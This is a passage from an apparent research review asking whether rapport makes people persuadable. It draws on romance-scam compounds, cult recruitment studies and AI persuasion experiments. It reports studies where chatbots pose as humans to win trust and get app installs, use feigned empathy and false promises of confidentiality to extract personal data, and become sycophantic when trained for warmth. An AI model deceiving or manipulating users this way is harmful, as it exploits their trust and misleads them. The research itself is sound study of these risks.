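The loneliness result seems to conflict with the compound workers' accounts. Gressel and colleagues report that the workers looked for lonely people who were eager to connect, and dropped those who had little money, replied rarely, kept expressing doubts or didn't warm to them. Perhaps loneliness doesn't distinguish victims from other dating-site users because many of them are lonely too. On the support site, people who had lost money were lonelier on average than those who had been fooled but lost nothing. However, this difference disappeared in an analysis that controlled for personality and romantic beliefs, and the fraud itself could have made people lonelier.

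Some people who had lost no money reported severe distress, and the lonelier ones tended to suffer more. It seems a person can become attached to a fraudster without paying.

The experience of one of Whitty's interviewees suggests that a request for money arouses less suspicion when it comes later in a relationship. He ended one online relationship after two weeks, when the other person claimed to be on a business trip to Nigeria and asked for money. During the interview, it emerged that a second fraudster was deceiving him. He believed this relationship was genuine because more than a year had passed before the other person asked for money. Such comparisons within one person are rare in this field, but the two fraudsters' stories also differed, and the mention of Nigeria may have put him on his guard.

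### Reported losses

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) received 23,159 complaints about confidence and romance fraud in 2025, up from 17,910 in 2024, according to its *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026). Reported losses rose from $672 million to $929 million. People aged 60 and over accounted for $584 million of the 2025 losses.

Many victims of romance-baiting are probably counted under cryptocurrency investment fraud, a separate category with losses of $7.2 billion in 2025. That total also includes losses by people who answered an advert or joined an investment group without any romance, so it doesn't measure what fraudsters gained through closeness. According to official statistics, losses to romance fraud in the UK were £99.7 million in 2021.

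All of these figures are too low, perhaps far too low. Buchanan and Whitty report that Action Fraud, the UK's national reporting centre, identified 592 victims in the year to April 2011. A national survey suggested that almost 230,000 people in Great Britain had fallen victim over roughly four years. If those cases were spread evenly over the period, there were nearly a hundred victims for each one Action Fraud identified. Survey estimates of rare events are unreliable, but even a large error would leave most cases unreported.

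Shame is one likely reason, since victims often blame themselves and other people blame them too. Another is that many don't know they are victims. In 2025, an FBI operation contacted 3,780 people who were losing money to cryptocurrency investment fraud, and 78% had not realised it.

Complaints are an even less reliable measure of AI use. Only 626 of the romance complaints in 2025 mentioned AI, with losses of $19 million, or about 2% of the total. Victims are unlikely to notice that a language model translated or drafted the messages. Every insider whom Gressel and colleagues asked in 2024 and 2025 was using one.

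### Closeness, selection and deceit

Romance fraud cases show, as the laboratory evidence does not, that people sometimes make ruinous payments to someone they feel close to. They don't establish that the victims paid because of that closeness, since the FBI's figures for 2025 show that fraudsters also take large sums from people without pretending to love them.

| Type of fraud | Complaints | Reported losses | Average per complaint |
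|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptocurrency investment | 61,559 | $7.23 billion | $117,000 |
| Technical and customer support | 47,794 | $2.13 billion | $45,000 |
| Confidence and romance | 23,159 | $929 million | $40,000 |
| Government impersonation | 32,424 | $798 million | $25,000 |

Tech support scams take about as much money per complaint as romance scams. The table can't be used to rank the two methods, because their victims differ in age and wealth and a few huge losses can distort an average. But scammers can evidently ruin people financially by using authority and fear, without building any rapport.

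Workers in scam compounds drop people who are poor, sceptical or cool towards them, so those who remain were already more likely to pay. This selection makes emotional closeness look more powerful than it is. A chatbot with millions of users could select people in the same way, and it might do great harm even if closeness added little to its influence over each person.

Deceit is harder to set aside, because these victims acted on false beliefs about who was writing and where the money was going. If Fiona's partner had existed and been in trouble, helping him might have been generous or rash, but it would have made sense. So would investing, if the profits on the screen had been real. The evidence therefore applies most directly to AI that passes as human. A companion app that users know to be a machine can't credibly promise to marry them and move to France, although it could still lie about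 an investment.

How victims behave after learning the truth can help separate the effect of deceit from that of attachment. The FBI estimates that its warnings saved victims $226 million in 2025, and one woman gave up a plan to sell her house and invest $500,000. For people like her, the fraud depended on the false belief. But most of Whitty's interviewees who had learned of the fraud from the police went back to the same fraudster or fell for a new one. Sorell and Whitty's *Online romance scams and victimhood* discusses people who paid even after the authorities had warned them.

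Those people may not have believed the warning. In the most telling cases, the fraudster confessed, claimed to have fallen in love during the fraud, and later asked for more money. A victim who stayed after the confession knew the original identity was false, so attachment explains why they stayed better than the first lie does. But the claim of love was a new lie, and Whitty doesn't report how many people this happened to.

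Better data could separate these causes. If police seized a compound's complete chat records, researchers could include the people who stopped replying as well as those who paid. If managers had assigned new contacts to whichever worker was free, some targets would have got a warm and skilful worker by chance and others a clumsy one, and any difference in their later losses would be evidence of what the conversation added. The handover to senior staff would help this comparison, because the same few people would have made the final requests to both groups.

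If some customers of the fake trading platforms came through a supposed lover and others through an advert, researchers could also use the platforms' records to compare deposits from people of similar age and wealth in each group. However, those who answered adverts may already have been keener to invest. Police and banks could also vary their warnings. They would give everyone proof that both the partner and the investment were false, but show a random half the proof about the partner first. If that half stopped paying sooner, belief in the partner probably influenced payments more than belief in the profits.

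## Religious recruitment: field studies of affection and joining

In the 1970s some new religious movements surrounded visitors with affection, and a few researchers counted how many of those visitors joined. Studies of romance fraud seldom have such a count, because nobody knows how many people a fraudster courted without success.

Love bombing is the usual name for giving a newcomer intense attention, praise and affection to draw them into a group. Most accounts trace the term to the Unification Church, which Sun Myung Moon founded in Korea in 1954. Its American members used the term for their own warmth, and critics later used it for a form of manipulation. By 1984 it was familiar enough to appear in a chapter title in *The Making of a Moonie*, the sociologist Barker's study of the church in Britain. According to a review in The Spectator (1984), members never left a guest alone. One told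 Barker that she had a beautiful nose, and at a workshop in San Francisco she received a rose as "beautiful person of the weekend".

Flattery can make people like a stranger within hours. Field researchers found that recruits who went on to join had usually formed a stronger bond with at least one member.

### Friends first, doctrine later

In *Becoming a World-Saver*, Lofland and Stark (1965) described the church's first American converts, using false names for the group and its members. They drew on observation inside the group from early 1962 to mid-1963, when it had 21 converts. They had full information on 15 of them.

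Lofland and Stark proposed seven conditions for conversion. Three concerned the person's earlier life: lasting and acute tension, a habit of seeing problems in religious terms, and a search for a new faith. The other four concerned the person's encounter with the group. The person had to meet the group at a turning point in life, form an emotional bond with a member, and have no outside ties strong enough to hold them back. Those six conditions were enough for someone to profess belief, but becoming a full-time worker for the cause also required intensive daily contact with members.

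Converts often grew attached to someone in the movement before they accepted its beliefs. Lofland and Stark wrote that conversion was, in a sense, "coming to accept the opinions of one's friends". "Miss Lee", who brought the movement to America, had lived in the founder's house in Korea because she enjoyed his company, and only later decided that his message was true. "Lester", a graduate student, still had intellectual doubts weeks after turning his life over to her.

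Personal attachment can also lead a recruit to leave a group before he stops believing its doctrine. A newly married student had grown close to Lester and Miss Lee and begun to accept the doctrine, but the group embarrassed his wife. One night he came in crying and said he was leaving, though he still thought the message was probably true. He left out of loyalty to his wife, and it took him months to stop believing.

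Bonds did not always lead to conversion. Lofland and Stark mention quite a few romantic attractions between members and outsiders that didn't end in conversion, but they don't say how many.

Rodney Stark and William Bainbridge (1980) found a similar order of events among Mormons, whose church is much larger and more respectable. *Networks and Religion* (2014) recounts written advice that told Mormons to make friends with non-Mormons while avoiding or playing down religion, and to mention their church only later. Stark and Bainbridge concluded that ordinary members, not missionaries, did most of the recruiting in this way. Romance-baiters also hold back their request until the target trusts them, but a Mormon neighbour is a real person who may want the friendship for its own sake.

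### Testing the model

*The Lofland-Stark Conversion Model* (Snow and Phillips, 1980) tested the model's seven conditions on the American branch of Nichiren Shoshu, a Buddhist movement from Japan. Snow took part in the movement for a year and a half, and the two researchers also drew a random sample of 504 members' testimonies from its newspaper.

Of these members, 82% were recruited by someone they already knew and 18% by strangers in the street. Snow had the impression that those recruited by strangers converted only if they then became close to a member. Most of the other conditions had little support. Only 22% of members had been searching among religions, and members usually kept or even improved their outside friendships. Many described having serious problems before they joined, but so do many people who never join anything. Snow and Phillips kept just two of the seven conditions,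 bonds with members and intensive interaction, and argued that conversion to any group is highly improbable without them.

The 82% is weaker evidence that friendship makes people easier to persuade than it looks, because it covers only people who joined and then testified in the movement's own newspaper. Nobody counted the friends and relatives who heard about the movement and declined. If members talk about their faith mainly to people they know, most recruits will be acquaintances even if friendship has no effect on persuasion. Members also approached strangers in public, but without knowing how many, we can't compare the two success rates.

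Greil and Rudy (1984), in *What Have We Learned From Process Models Of Conversion?*, compared ten case studies, including these two. Bonds with members seemed important in eight. The exceptions were a UFO group that discouraged close ties but demanded total commitment, and a study of Mormons. The Mormon study fits poorly with Stark and Bainbridge's findings, although Greil and Rudy doubted that the people in it had really converted. They judged intensive involvement important in all ten cases, although they recorded no evidence about it for the Mormons. Outside ties were weak or absent in six cases, five of which involved groups that the public regarded as deviant.

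Greil and Rudy also warn that converts tend to retell their past to fit their new beliefs. They trust converts' accounts of events more than their accounts of feelings. A convert's memory of who introduced them to the group is therefore better evidence than a memory of being desperately lonely at the time.

### How many joined and how many stayed

Barker followed more than 1,000 people who had agreed to attend a Unification Church residential workshop in the London area in 1979, which let her count those who did not join as well as those who did. Barker (2011) recalls in *Stepping out of the Ivory Tower* that 90% did not join, and that most of those who joined left of their own accord within two years. A church member had suggested the study to her because he was worried that another sociologist's forthcoming paper on the church relied only on a disaffected former member and the media. She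 insisted on independent funding and a full list of British members before she began.

According to The Spectator's review of her book, 10% joined for more than a week and 4% were full-time members two years later. Others who cite the book say 8% joined for more than a week. A summary quoted in Wikipedia's *The Making of a Moonie* (2015) adds that 5% were members after one year. The table applies these percentages to a round 1,000 people.

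| Stage | People remaining | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Attended a workshop | 1,000 | |
| Joined for more than a week | 80–100 | 8–10% |
| Still members after one year | About 50 | 50–63% |
| Full-time members after two years | About 40 | About 80% |

Nine in ten people went home without joining after a stay in which members paid them constant attention. Roughly half of those who joined left within a year, but few left in the year after that. The remaining members may have become more attached, or the people most likely to leave may have already left.

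The percentages also depend on where the count begins, because people who agree to a residential workshop are already unusually interested. Among everyone who visited a church centre, fewer than one in 200 were still in the movement after two years, according to the same summary.

The American psychiatrist Mark Galanter followed 104 workshop guests in the United States at around the same time, and Barker describes the results as remarkably similar to hers. Galanter also tested the guests, and Greil and Rudy report that those who joined had a stronger need for company and fewer ties outside the church than those who didn't. This fits the idea that affection works best on people who are short of it. But if about a tenth of the guests joined, as in London, the comparison rests on only about ten converts.

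Barker concluded that the church's methods were neither irresistible nor irreversible, and her figures support this. But forty people in every thousand gave up their ordinary lives for at least two years after a short stay with strangers, which few advertisers or politicians could match. How much of that was due to affection is unknown. Finding out would have required some workshops with the same lectures but much less affectionate hosts.

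### The brainwashing dispute

Many parents could not believe that their children had joined freely. Some paid "deprogrammers" to kidnap their adult children and hold them until they gave up the faith. The idea that the children had been brainwashed gained support after November 1978, when more than 900 followers of Jim Jones died in a mass suicide and murder at Jonestown in Guyana.

In *The process of brainwashing*, Singer, a psychologist who sided with the parents, traces the word "brainwashing" to a colloquial Chinese expression meaning "wash brain" and to the indoctrination of prisoners in the Korean War. Unlike those prisoners, who were under guard, most religious recruits could walk out. Richardson, in *A Critique of "Brainwashing" Claims About New Religious Movements*, notes that the theory's supporters answered this difference by arguing that recruiters needed no physical force if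 they could manipulate people through affection or guilt.

According to Barker (1986), in *Religious Movements*, most supporters of the brainwashing theory were psychologists or psychiatrists, and most sociologists rejected it. The supporters had rarely studied current members. They relied mainly on former members, especially those who had been deprogrammed, who condemned the movements much more harshly than people who had left on their own. This seriously weakens their evidence, because deprogrammers give captives a theory of what happened as well as a reason to leave. In 1987 a board of the American Psychological Association rejected the *Report of the Task Force on Deceptive and Indirect Techniques of Persuasion and Control* by Singer, Goldstein and colleagues.

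Some of the sociologists, including Barker, went to conferences that the Unification Church paid for, and others in the field objected. This is a reason to be more cautious about these sociologists' impressions of the church than about a count of who joined and who left.

The two sides agreed more about affection than their language suggests. Snow and Phillips saw little evidence that anyone had forced converts to join, but they thought conversion was hardly possible without emotional bonds. In an early article, *Living the Divine Principle*, Barker accepted that brainwashing might explain a few cases. Galanti, an anthropologist, made a concession from the other side in *Brainwashing and the Moonies* (1984), published in a journal devoted to the dangers of cults. She had attended a three-day workshop in California under a false identity, expecting to see brainwashing. She didn't find it,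 but felt members influencing her in subtle and powerful ways.

Both sides thought that affection helped to draw people in, but they disagreed about whether a recruit who had received it could still refuse. Barker's count shows that recruits in general could, since about 900 in 1,000 did. Influence that most people resist can still be manipulative, as a fraudster's is. The better objection to some of the church's recruiting is that it was deceptive. The New York Review of Books describes a young man called Chris who spent weeks at a farm in Boonville, California, without anyone telling him that it belonged to the Unification Church.

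### What the bonds did

The bonds Chris formed at Boonville kept him there long enough to hear the message. He had found college lonely, and the farm offered "the warmth and free acceptance for which I had been searching". He signed up for a second week and then three more. A chatbot that is good company can also bring people back, but it can't fill their whole day or listen in on their calls home, as members did at the farm. A user can close the app and ask a friend for an opinion.

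New bonds also replaced old ones. Most of Lofland and Stark's converts had nobody nearby close enough to notice the change and object. One student did have someone, a worried wife, and he left. Nichiren Shoshu recruited people without this kind of isolation, probably because joining it caused less alarm. If this is right, a chatbot would not need to isolate someone to sell them a subscription, but it might need to if the aim were something their family would try to stop. It couldn't physically move them away from their family, but conversations with a chatbot are private unless the user shares them, so relatives may not learn that there is anything to object to.

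The early converts lived together and paid their wages into a common fund, so anyone who left stood to lose their home and their friends at once. Some had already lost their families; one man's mother disowned him when he wrote to her about his new faith. It took about 11 months to persuade his sister to give up her flat and move in with the group. Within two months she went from lukewarm belief to complete dedication. Chatbot users don't face the same loss of housing if they quit, though they may grieve for the chatbot.

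Living together also meant that when a convert began to doubt, several believers were there to argue against the doubts. Greil and Rudy describe conversion as coming to see the world as one's new friends see it. One chatbot is a poor substitute for a household of people who have all committed their lives to the same belief. An operator could simulate a group by running several personas, but would have to convince the user that they were real people.

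The closest parallel to a chatbot in these studies is the junior group leader in Nichiren Shoshu. The leader, usually the member who had recruited the newcomer, was supposed to learn the newcomer's hopes, answer questions, stay in constant touch and build "a warm and close relationship". Members phoned Snow every day, at all hours. Newcomers still lived at home, so the movement could change people's beliefs and habits without shared housing. A chatbot could do much of the leader's work for far more people at once.

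But the leader also took newcomers to the movement's meetings, held four evenings a week, and introduced them to other believers. Snow and Phillips could not separate the effect of the leader's attention from the effect of the meetings. An extremist group that used a chatbot to befriend recruits might still need people to take over before anyone made a serious commitment.

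## Single conversations with AI: warmth against information

Researchers can easily compare friendly chatbots with colder ones, a comparison nobody made with the affectionate recruiters of the 1970s. They can tell one copy of a model to be friendly and another to be matter-of-fact, have both argue the same case, and randomly assign people to them. The conversations mostly last five to fifteen minutes, which is long enough for liking and some rapport to form, but not attachment.

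### Political arguments

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) compared plain argument with some well-known persuasion strategies that depend on rapport. The researchers were from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and several universities. In experiments with 76,977 people in the UK, a language model tried to change each person's view on a political issue in a conversation of up to ten turns. People rated their agreement on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation.

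Each model received one of eight instructions at random. The simplest was just to be as persuasive as possible. The deep canvassing instruction was to draw out the person's views and listen before arguing. Other instructions were to tell stories, to appeal to the person's own moral values, or to present plenty of facts and evidence.

Models instructed to use information moved opinion the most, by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for the simplest instruction. The second-best instruction beat the simplest one by only 1.4 points, while deep canvassing and moral appeals did worse than the simplest one. Storytelling was also less persuasive than information, according to AISI's summary of the results, *How do AI models persuade?* Telling the model about the person's opinions and background added less than half a point.

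This fits the finding by Santoro and colleagues that human canvassers' stories were no more persuasive when the canvassers listened well. The experiment shows that listening is a poor substitute for facts, but it can't show whether a warm chatbot would be more persuasive than a cold one that presented the same facts, because a chatbot that spends its turns asking questions has fewer left for arguing. One version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation under the information instruction and fewer than ten under the others.

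Claim density is the number of fact-checkable claims that a persuader makes in a conversation. Across the eight instructions, each extra claim went with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The claims didn't have to be true. Under the information instruction, only 62% of the claims from that GPT-4o version were accurate, compared with 78% under the other instructions. But telling another model to make things up did not make it more persuasive, so the errors were probably a by-product of making so many claims.

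*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) supports the same conclusion with a later set of experiments. The researchers compared AI with human persuaders in 18,978 typed conversations, without telling people which they were talking to. The humans ranged from members of the public to elite debaters, including four world champions. The AI beat the debaters by 4.6 points. Across 13 sets of persuaders, human and AI, claim density predicted persuasive effect with an R² of 0.89, where 1 would be a perfect fit.

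That figure comes from group averages, and AI models differ from people in many ways besides how many claims they make. So the researchers also limited the AI to messages of about 55 words and made it take a minute and a half over each. Its claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. People found the slowed AI more human-like, but it persuaded them less. They rated its arguments about 12 points weaker and felt about seven points less understood, so the restrictions also reduced apparent warmth, though less than they reduced information.

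The claim counts also don't explain how the practised debaters matched the slowed AI while making fewer than five claims per conversation, less than half as many as the AI made. Perhaps they chose better arguments, or perhaps rapport made up the difference.

However, the human persuaders' own accounts give no sign that rapport helped. They reported relying more on stories, the other person's values, or open questions and reflective listening than on facts in 71% of their conversations. These relational conversations were no more persuasive than the factual ones. The persuaders chose their approach, though, and may have turned to stories when they knew few facts or when the other person seemed hard to convince.

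### Taking the warmth away

In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) took a chatbot that talks people out of conspiracy theories and changed one feature at a time. In the first of two experiments, 1,290 American adults each described a conspiracy theory they believed, rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100, and discussed it with GPT-4. The standard version rebutted the person's reasons with evidence. The researchers told other versions to inform rather than persuade, to keep replies as short as possible, or to persuade without evidence or reasoning.

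A second model then rated each chatbot's first message for rapport-building, such as validating the person and finding shared values, and for use of facts. The table gives these ratings relative to the standard version, in standard deviations, which measure how much conversations usually vary.

| Version | Rapport-building | Facts and evidence | Fall in belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | – | – | 10.9 points |
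| Inform, don't persuade | −1.42 | −0.17 | 11.6 points |
| Be brief | −1.12 | −0.35 | 13.8 points |
| Use no evidence | −0.03 | −1.90 | 3.8 points |

When GPT-4 had to inform or be brief, it dropped much of the warmth but kept most of the evidence, and belief fell at least as much as before. The version without evidence stayed just as warm, telling stories and asking people to think about, for example, the victims of 9/11, but belief fell only about a third as much. Some of that smaller drop may not be due to persuasion, because in the second experiment belief also fell by 1.4 points among people who had talked to an AI about something unrelated, such as cats and dogs.

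This study came closer than any other to removing rapport from a persuasive AI conversation, and the researchers detected no loss of persuasion when they did so. But they could reliably detect only large differences, of six or seven points. If rapport had contributed two or three of the 10.9 points, they would probably have missed it.

The second experiment, with 903 people and a newer model, replaced the conversation with a single message tailored to the person's belief. The message had an estimated 79% of the conversation's effect, so any rapport built through back-and-forth was not essential. Hackenburg and colleagues found a bigger gap in 2025, when conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a written message. But their message was only 200 words long, and a conversation leaves room for more facts as well as more rapport.

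Conspiracy theories are also a subject on which the AI has plenty of good evidence to offer, whereas a fraudster selling a fake investment has to invent evidence or do without. The version of the AI that used no evidence is therefore the better guide to fraud, and its results suggest that a warm stranger with no evidence has little success. But that version was trying to talk people out of a strongly held belief, and someone who already hopes to get rich may need less convincing.

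### Adding warmth

A study that removes warmth from a chatbot with strong arguments could miss the effect of adding more. *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) tested added warmth. Its 407 participants read about an invented city that faced flooding and decided whether to approve a budget that experts recommended to cover the risks of a new flood barrier. An AI assistant then argued that the experts had exaggerated those risks, using the same counterarguments with everyone. With half of the participants, the assistant showed warmth by praising their questions and using emojis. Independently, half got explanations that referred to their own job, studies or hobbies.

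Warmth and references to people's backgrounds each made the assistant less persuasive when added alone. With either feature, it lowered people's confidence in the experts by about seven points less than the plain assistant did. With both, it lowered confidence by 3.6 points less than the plain assistant, a difference that could easily be chance.

Among assistants that referred to the person's background, the warm one was three or four points more persuasive than the neutral one. The researchers suggest that personal references may seem out of place in a neutral voice. Companion apps routinely combine warmth with personal knowledge, so this combination is more relevant to them than emojis alone. But an assistant that combined them was no more persuasive than one that was neither warm nor personal.

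The finding that warmth backfires is weak. The effects were smaller than the experiment could reliably detect, and they lost statistical significance once the researchers controlled for the length and readability of the answers. Emojis may also seem out of place in a discussion of flood defences, and people already found the neutral assistant fairly warm. The experiment is better evidence that adding friendliness to the same arguments doesn't make them much more persuasive.

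People's decisions did not follow their stated confidence. Between 54% and 60% of those who had first approved the budget rejected it after talking to the assistant, and the assistant's style made no detectable difference. Warmth and personal references also did not change how much people trusted it. Participants who considered themselves knowledgeable about AI trusted the assistant's competence less than others did, but followed its advice more often.

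Trust ratings are therefore a poor stand-in for influence, yet some studies of warmth measure only ratings. In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions*, Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) had 115 people, with an average age of 21, talk to versions of Google's Gemini. For half of the participants, the researchers varied the chatbot's warmth and competence. Going from the least to the most competent version raised trust by 2.3 points on a seven-point scale. Going from the coldest to the warmest raised it by 0.6 points, and nearly all of that gain came from the step from cold to moderately warm. If this result holds for commercial chatbots, which are already friendly, making them friendlier would add little trust. Warmth did much more to make the chatbot seem human.

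Researchers can also raise rapport by giving the chatbot an invented past like the user's. In *Dynamic In-Group Persona Generation for Enhancing Human-AI Rapport* (Oh, Jung and colleagues, 2026), a chatbot asked users about a career worry, then took on the persona of someone who had been through something similar, such as a computer science graduate who had struggled to get into AI research. Among 170 people, those who talked to such a persona felt more rapport after one session than those whose chatbot had no persona. The shared worry resembles the shared birthdays and fingerprints in Burger's experiments. But the chatbot never asked for a favour, so the study did not test whether the extra rapport would make people more likely to grant one.

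*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) does link a friendly tactic to people changing their answers. Advisers tried to talk people into particular answers to reasoning questions, and flattery was the strategy most closely associated with success. The advisers did not flatter people at random, though, and a persuader may well praise the thinking of someone who is already starting to agree.

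### Warm models and false answers

Yazan and colleagues gave every version of their assistant the same arguments, but in a commercial product, making a model warmer can also change what it tells people. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher trained models on answers rewritten in a warmer style (*Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, 2025). The rewriting instructions called for empathy, reassurance and the informal tone of a trusted friend, and required every fact to stay the same. The resulting models still made more errors and agreed more often with users' false beliefs. Perhaps they had also learned to avoid unwelcome truths, as people often do when they write warmly.

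A wrong answer can mislead someone who feels no connection to the chatbot, so this is not rapport-based influence. But it complicates comparisons between warm and cold products. If users of the warmer one come to believe more false things, the cause might be rapport or worse information. An agreeable model would also be less likely to contradict a conspiracy theorist with evidence, which is what changed minds in Costello and colleagues' experiments.

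Users are unlikely to notice the errors. In the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no relation to whether people felt the persuader had lied or made things up. Jones and colleagues found that an AI adviser that always argued for the wrong answer still persuaded people 48% of the time when they were not told the right answers afterwards.

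### Donations and personal data

An argument that changes people's opinions may not change their behaviour. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier work in which conversations full of information were less effective at getting people to take political action. In the last of their 2026 experiments, they therefore let people donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Before deciding, each person chatted with an AI that tried to persuade them to donate, a professional canvasser whose firm had raised money for the charity for seven years, or an AI that discussed something unrelated. The canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and the persuasive AI by 21.3 pence.

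Liking did seem to matter in the compliance experiments, and the favours requested there resemble a charity donation more than a change of opinion. The researchers told the AI to explain what a donation would achieve rather than to befriend people. But people also rated it as more empathetic and more enjoyable to talk to than the canvassers, so the result can't separate the effect of warmth from that of information. The persuasion might have caused those ratings, since people may think well of someone who has just convinced them. The canvassers were also probably more used to talking than typing.

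The result that most supports rapport as a channel for manipulation concerns what people reveal. In *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information*, Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 502 people to four kinds of chatbot. An ordinary chatbot, which had no instructions to collect personal information, rarely asked for any. A direct one asked outright. A helpful one was meant to answer the user's question before asking. A reciprocal one was meant to do the same, but also to offer empathy and emotional support, tell short stories about other people's experiences, and promise confidentiality.

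The reciprocal chatbot collected significantly more personal information than the ordinary one, and people trusted it just as much. None of its users reported discomfort, but people showed discomfort in a third of the conversations with the direct chatbot, and one said it felt like an interrogation.

But the ordinary chatbot is a poor comparison for measuring rapport's effect, because it hardly ever asked for anything. The helpful chatbot is a better comparison because it asked about as often as the reciprocal chatbot but didn't offer emotional support. The helpful and direct chatbots both collected more information than the reciprocal one, so by quantity alone, warmth made the chatbot worse at extracting data.

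Those totals included lies, however. The researchers confirmed 40 cases of people giving false details, mostly by checking their answers against the recruitment platform's records. Of these people, 33 had talked to the direct or the helpful chatbot and only four to the reciprocal one. Warmth seems to have made people more honest and less suspicious, even though they revealed less. A few true answers may be more useful to someone who plans to use the information later than many answers given under a false name.

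Rapport may not fully explain this honesty. The reciprocal chatbot's questions followed more naturally from the conversation, and it promised confidentiality, a promise that would have been a lie in a real attack. Most of what people disclosed was also fairly mundane, such as their age, hobbies and country, rather than something a user might confide only to a companion.

### Months later

The effects of a single conversation mostly fade, so lasting influence would probably take repeated contact. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect on opinion remained after a month. For the 2026 experiments, the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later. Among those who answered, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had shrunk from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish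 from zero. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, people received another £1 bonus, and those who had talked to the persuasive AI no longer gave detectably more than the others.

All the persuaders in the 2026 experiments, human and AI, were also strangers to the people they talked to. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that much persuasion by text is between people who know each other, such as friends, or doctors and their patients, and that a relationship can make a message unusually effective. They warn that AI's advantage over strangers may not hold against people the listener already knows and trusts. By the same reasoning, a chatbot that someone has confided in for months may be more persuasive than the unfamiliar ones in these experiments, and its warmth may have a larger effect.

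## Trials lasting days to months

Testing whether repeated contact makes a chatbot more influential requires bringing the same people back day after day, which costs far more than studying a single conversation. Several groups have run such trials, lasting from five days to about three months. Most measured how people felt about the AI or whether it changed their opinions. Only one reports what happened when an AI befriended people and then asked them to do something.

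### A week of friendship, then a request

Gressel and colleagues, who interviewed the scam-compound workers, also tested whether an AI could win people's trust as those workers do. They recruited volunteers, mostly through a university, for what they called a study of how people form relationships online. Each volunteer texted two partners on WhatsApp for seven days, spending at least 15 minutes a day with each. One partner was a person with six hours of training, and the other was an AI posing as a person. Both followed a week-long plan based on scammers' playbooks but kept the friendship platonic. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app.

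In questionnaires at the end, volunteers reported trusting the AI more than the human partner (p = 0.007, so a gap this large would be very unlikely if people trusted both equally). The gap was clearest for emotional trust, such as feeling able to confide in the partner. The difference in trust that the partner would keep promises could have been due to chance. When asked to install an app, 46% of volunteers installed the AI's and 18% installed the human partner's.

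Those percentages are based on only 22 people, because ten of the 32 who enrolled withdrew. About ten people installed the AI's app and four installed the human's. Gressel and colleagues call the difference significant but report no test of it. Since everyone had both partners, a suitable test counts only the people who installed one app but not the other. If the partners were equally persuasive, each of these people would be equally likely to have installed either app. The p-value depends on how many people installed both apps, which can't be worked out from the percentages.

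| Installed both apps | Only the AI's app | Only the human's app | p (two-sided exact test) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 0 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 7 | 1 | 0.07 |
| 2 | 8 | 2 | 0.11 |
| 1 | 9 | 3 | 0.15 |
| 0 | 10 | 4 | 0.18 |

The difference passes the usual threshold of 0.05 only if everyone who installed the human partner's app also installed the AI's.

The two requests also differed. The human recommended a puzzle app and the AI a productivity app, which some volunteers may have had more use for. The AI also used a different pretext, claiming to have helped improve the app, so trying it looked like a favour to a friend.

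Both partners also introduced themselves as part of the study team, which makes both rates a poor guide to what people would do for a stranger they met online. Installing an app for a university researcher is fairly safe, and some volunteers may have thought it was part of the study. The shared introduction can't explain why the AI did better.

The withdrawals matter less for the comparison between partners, because each remaining volunteer judged both. But people left because they lacked time or lost interest, so those who stayed probably enjoyed the chats more than most. If none of the ten who left would have installed anything, the installation rates fall to 31% and 13%.

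Volunteers sent 70% to 80% of their messages to the AI. One called chatting with it "almost addictive", much as one of Whitty's interviewees had felt addicted to a fraudster's emails. The AI may have won trust because it was warmer, or only because it was livelier than a university employee chatting as part of the job. Real scam workers might have done better than the human partners here, because they have months of practice and strong reasons to succeed.

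Together, these results are fair evidence that an AI passing as human can win at least as much trust as a briefly trained person can. They are much weaker evidence that the trust led people to comply. Testing that would have required a second group, in which the same AI asked people to install the app on the first day.

### Four weeks with warmer and colder models

The month-long trial in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* randomly varied the AI's warmth. Hannah Rose Kirk, who also led the paper on socioaffective alignment, ran it with colleagues at Oxford and AISI. A language model processes text as long lists of numbers. By training on pairs of friendly and formal replies, the researchers found a pattern, called a steering vector, that they could add to these numbers to make the model more relationship-seeking, or subtract to make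 it less so. They could adjust the strength of the effect by changing how much of the pattern they added or subtracted.

Written instructions can also make a model friendlier, but users can get the model to stop following them. The steered model hardly changed its manner when simulated users asked it to.

The researchers assigned 2,028 British adults to one of five versions of an AI, ranging from strongly relationship-avoiding to strongly relationship-seeking. Participants talked to their version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Half discussed personal and emotional matters, and half debated government policy. Independently of this split, half had a version that remembered earlier conversations. Another 1,506 people had a single conversation and answered questions again a month later.

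People who used the relationship-seeking versions became more attached than people who used the relationship-avoiding ones. On 100-point scales, they were 6.0 points sadder when the week's conversations ended and felt 10.3 points better understood. Attachment peaked at half the maximum dose. The strongest dose put people off, perhaps because it seems absurd for a machine to claim feelings and a life history. The researchers estimated that a typical model released in 2025 was a little below the dose at which attachment peaked.

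The measure closest to compliance was reliance, which combined wanting to discuss problems with the AI between sessions and having used its information or acted on its advice that week. Relationship-seeking versions raised reliance by only 2.7 points. Topic made a larger difference, with reliance 8.6 points higher among people who discussed personal matters than among those who debated policy. A conversation about sleeping badly produces more advice that a user can act on right away than a debate about taxes does.

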